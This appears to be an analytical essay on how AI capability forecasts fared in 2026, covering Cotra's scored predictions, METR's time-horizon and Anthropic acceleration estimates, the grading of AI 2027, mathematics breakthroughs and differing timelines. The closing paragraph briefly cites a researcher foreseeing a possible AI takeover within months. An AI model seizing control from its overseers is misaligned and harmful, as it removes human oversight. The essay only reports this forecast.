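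That clustering fits Alexander's suggestion that people may simply name a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem. Their dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys if they always named the same wait, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. The median change was three years. Some forecasts that seem to misjudge the remaining research may therefore come from people who never estimated it.

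Mathematics was an exception. The median date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university contest, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, which was still eleven years too late. This change is hard to explain by a new view of the pace of AI in general, because most of the researchers' other dates moved later.

### Ten predictions for 2026

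In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she named one task she gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do and a harder one she gave it a 20% chance of being able to do. She scored these predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
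|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
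| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her predictions, the two kinds of game task a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

That figure is an impression, and a simple count gives it less support. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came evenly through the year. By then she had two clear successes, one probable one, and the mathematics paper, which she considered beaten "in spirit". That total of three or four is close to what she should have expected, and most of the surprise came from one field.

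Cotra gave the wedding only a 20% chance, so it shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction either. She writes that AI seems to have every component needed for the birthday party, yet she hasn't seen one do the whole task. Perhaps someone could get an AI to do it, but with more setup and expense than a child's party is worth. Or combining the components may take reliability and judgement that a list of components leaves out, much as proven parts of a chemical plant can fail when engineers first connect them. She expects weaknesses in reliability and judgement to cause much more trouble with a real wedding.

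Producing a mathematics paper also turned out to involve two tasks, doing the mathematics and writing it up. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed them. When Cotra announced that her prediction had failed, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write it up on their own. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and had underestimated the writing.

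Cotra acknowledges that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. She therefore doesn't think AI's early success on them should automatically raise her probability for much bigger milestones, such as AI that could replace all of a leading company's technical staff.

### Forecasts on a single scale

Some predictions concern one measured quantity, such as METR's time horizon. They can be wrong about the present level or the pace, but checking them can't reveal a mistake about what research remains, because they don't cover that.

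The same January post forecast that the best 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, doubling roughly every five months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor, which is a doubling every two months. But METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, the low end of which would mean almost no progress. Cotra took the result as a sign that her forecast was too low, but not as a precise measurement.

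The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar forecast for the stricter 80% horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute reports that on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, almost nine tenths of the growth expected by the end of the year had occurred in 18 days.

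The experts may have underestimated the pace, but much of their error came from a starting level that was already out of date. Training a frontier model takes longer than 18 days, so Mythos must have existed, at least inside Anthropic, when the questionnaire went out. The experts' forecast implied a doubling every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019.

Another answer from the same survey is harder to defend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. A horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by autumn 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months. For it to take until 2030, each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than two years. Either the experts expected the research after 2026 to be much harder, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters were more consistent, forecasting 3.5 hours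 for the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario can be tested more fully because it makes many connected predictions. The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* by comparing how fast each measured quantity is changing with its pace in the scenario. In the first grading, in early 2026, the combined pace was about 65% of the predicted one. By August it was roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the forecasters included and how they averaged them.

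Averaging lowered the result in the first grading, where the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The forecasters preferred the averaged figure because seven of their fifteen predictions were about computing power, and they did not want those to dominate. They explained that most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable a given amount of computing power makes AI. A correct forecast for data centres does not resolve that uncertainty.

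Summarizing the result as a single speed treats the scenario's errors as errors of pace. This works fairly well for the technical predictions. The section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events closely. The figure for how much AI speeds up research on AI software was much lower than the others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of that speed-up at the scenario's starting point. Their original overestimate later looked like slow progress.

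The predictions about politics and companies fit events less well. In the scenario, the leading company starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the forecasters put the real lead at up to two months. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had not changed, although the forecasters suspect they chose a poor measure. China's government had not merged its AI projects, a merger the scenario places in mid-2026.

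A slower pace may still explain the last miss. If events have moved at 75% of the scenario's pace since its publication in April 2025, an event it predicted for the middle of 2026 would arrive around November. In August it was too early to tell whether the event was late or would never happen.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic to calculate that the world was five months ahead of the scenario, not behind it. The two results don't contradict each other. The August grade averaged many measures over more than a year, while METR estimated one company's recent pace using internal data. Overall progress can be behind the scenario even when the current pace is faster than the scenario requires.

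### The mathematics results

Mathematics has the clearest examples of AI progress arriving earlier than predicted. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024 but won gold at the Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although some people suspected that nobody had seriously tried those problems or that similar solutions already existed. By the autumn, AI had produced hundreds of results that experts had sought for years, and OpenAI's system had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

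Many computer scientists had expected such a result to come when much less AI research remained to be done. In September, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He now criticises people who respond to each achievement by naming a new one that would change their minds. That habit also makes forecasts harder to score, because critics who revise their list of obstacles after each success can never find an error in it.

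But the old expectation that AI would master mathematics last, after all the ordinary skills, was partly wrong. AI solved a Millennium problem while robots still couldn't fold laundry at human speed and no AI had planned a wedding. AI also mastered chess before it had these ordinary skills.

Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open new areas of the subject. Patel agrees that AI has made more progress on problems with checkable answers, such as finding a counterexample, than on building new theories. But he replies that if AI lacks those abilities, it solved a Millennium problem without them.

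The ability to invent new fields turned out to be unnecessary for proving famous theorems. It may still be necessary for doing everything a great mathematician does, and the recent results provide little evidence about how far away it is. Automatic checking also gave developers an unlimited supply of practice problems with reliable grading, so mathematics probably advanced faster than AI as a whole. Overestimating the remaining research and underestimating the pace would each make a forecast too late, and the results don't show how much each error contributed.

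### Measuring the pace inside Anthropic

We can infer the pace of research only indirectly from scored predictions. METR tried to measure it by having the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

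The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

Unreleased models are important evidence because they make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

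METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. As an example, Davidson says that progress became easier for a while as developers got more out of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts.

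The estimate is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check it.

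Combining data from several companies can also show an acceleration that none of them experienced. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Combined growth sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following one company, but for the same reason it can't establish the pace of the whole field.

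Still, a pace of about 1.9 is faster than most people expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and that METR's own staff hadn't expected a large acceleration. These expectations were wrong about pace, and METR could tell without waiting for any milestone.

The measurement is much less informative about how much work remains. An index built from tests can rise only through tasks that someone has specified and can score. In METR's 2025 study of time horizons, researchers also rated how messy each task was, meaning how much it resembled awkward real-world work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model then succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Scores on tidy tasks are therefore a poor guide to how far AI has come on messy ones, although those models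 are long out of date and a lower success rate doesn't by itself mean slower progress. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Suppose that, at the old pace, a milestone needs ten years of work on well-specified problems and ten years of work on judgement, and that researchers pursue both at once. If the pace doubles only for the well-specified problems, they finish those in five years, but the milestone still takes ten. If the pace doubles for both, the milestone takes five. METR's figure is compatible with either case.

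Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the acceleration continues and that progress on the index is the kind of progress superintelligence needs. The second assumption is easy to miss in dramatic extrapolations like this one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports the first assumption but has little bearing on the second.

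### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, two people looked at much the same evidence and gave dates about ten years apart. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

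Patel cites METR's report and two other signs of a faster pace. During the summer, the OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much progress they get from it.

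Patel's central argument is about what remains to be done before AI can do AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so an AI that proves theorems but can't invent new theories leaves much of their work undone. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, and deep learning has needed little new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, whose main ingredient other researchers had already described. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If persistence and the ability to connect known ideas are enough, AI research needs roughly the abilities that AI has just shown in mathematics.

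Patel mainly removed items from the list of remaining research, but he still thinks today's systems have more to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats his long-standing view that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate office work. He expects automated researchers to supply the missing abilities quickly.

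Erdil disputes the speed of that last step. He told Patel that he differs from forecasters such as Kokotajlo mainly in how much he believes in a "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep speeding up AI research, by a very large factor, without more computing power or real-world data. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

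By their own accounts, Patel and Erdil disagree mostly about pace, specifically how it will change once AI does the research. Neither says that measuring the current pace would settle the disagreement. The focus on pace is a change for Erdil, who stressed lasting deficiencies in AI's abilities in the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo.

Erdil's median still implies a view about remaining work. Suppose he gives a 20% chance to a software explosion before 2029, and that it would bring full automation by 2040. For an even chance overall by 2040, the other 80% of cases must contribute 30 percentage points, which means a chance of about 38% without such an explosion. If he gives the explosion 10%, the figure is 44%. Either way, Erdil thinks that without such an explosion, full automation will more likely than not take longer than fourteen years. Patel gives no date for that case, so it is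 unclear from his essay whether he agrees.

The ten-year gap also exaggerates their disagreement because one forecast is for AI that matches the best experts in every field and the other is for the automation of all work, which could also require large numbers of robots. Patel had expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

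During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their AGI dates later, but Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who revised a previously published date moved it earlier.

Lifland moved his dates later mostly for reasons related to pace, chiefly his correction for diminishing returns to research. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier after changing his estimates of both pace and remaining work.

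In August, two forecasters drew different conclusions from early results by P-Zero Research. The results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. Halstead concluded that less progress remained before AI reached human-level taste than he had thought, and so probably before it reached human-level coding too.

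After METR's report in November, more people moved their forecast dates, mostly citing the faster pace of research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, including those of many sceptics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went furthest, seeing a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Unusually, Davidson reported separately how his views on pace and on remaining work had changed.
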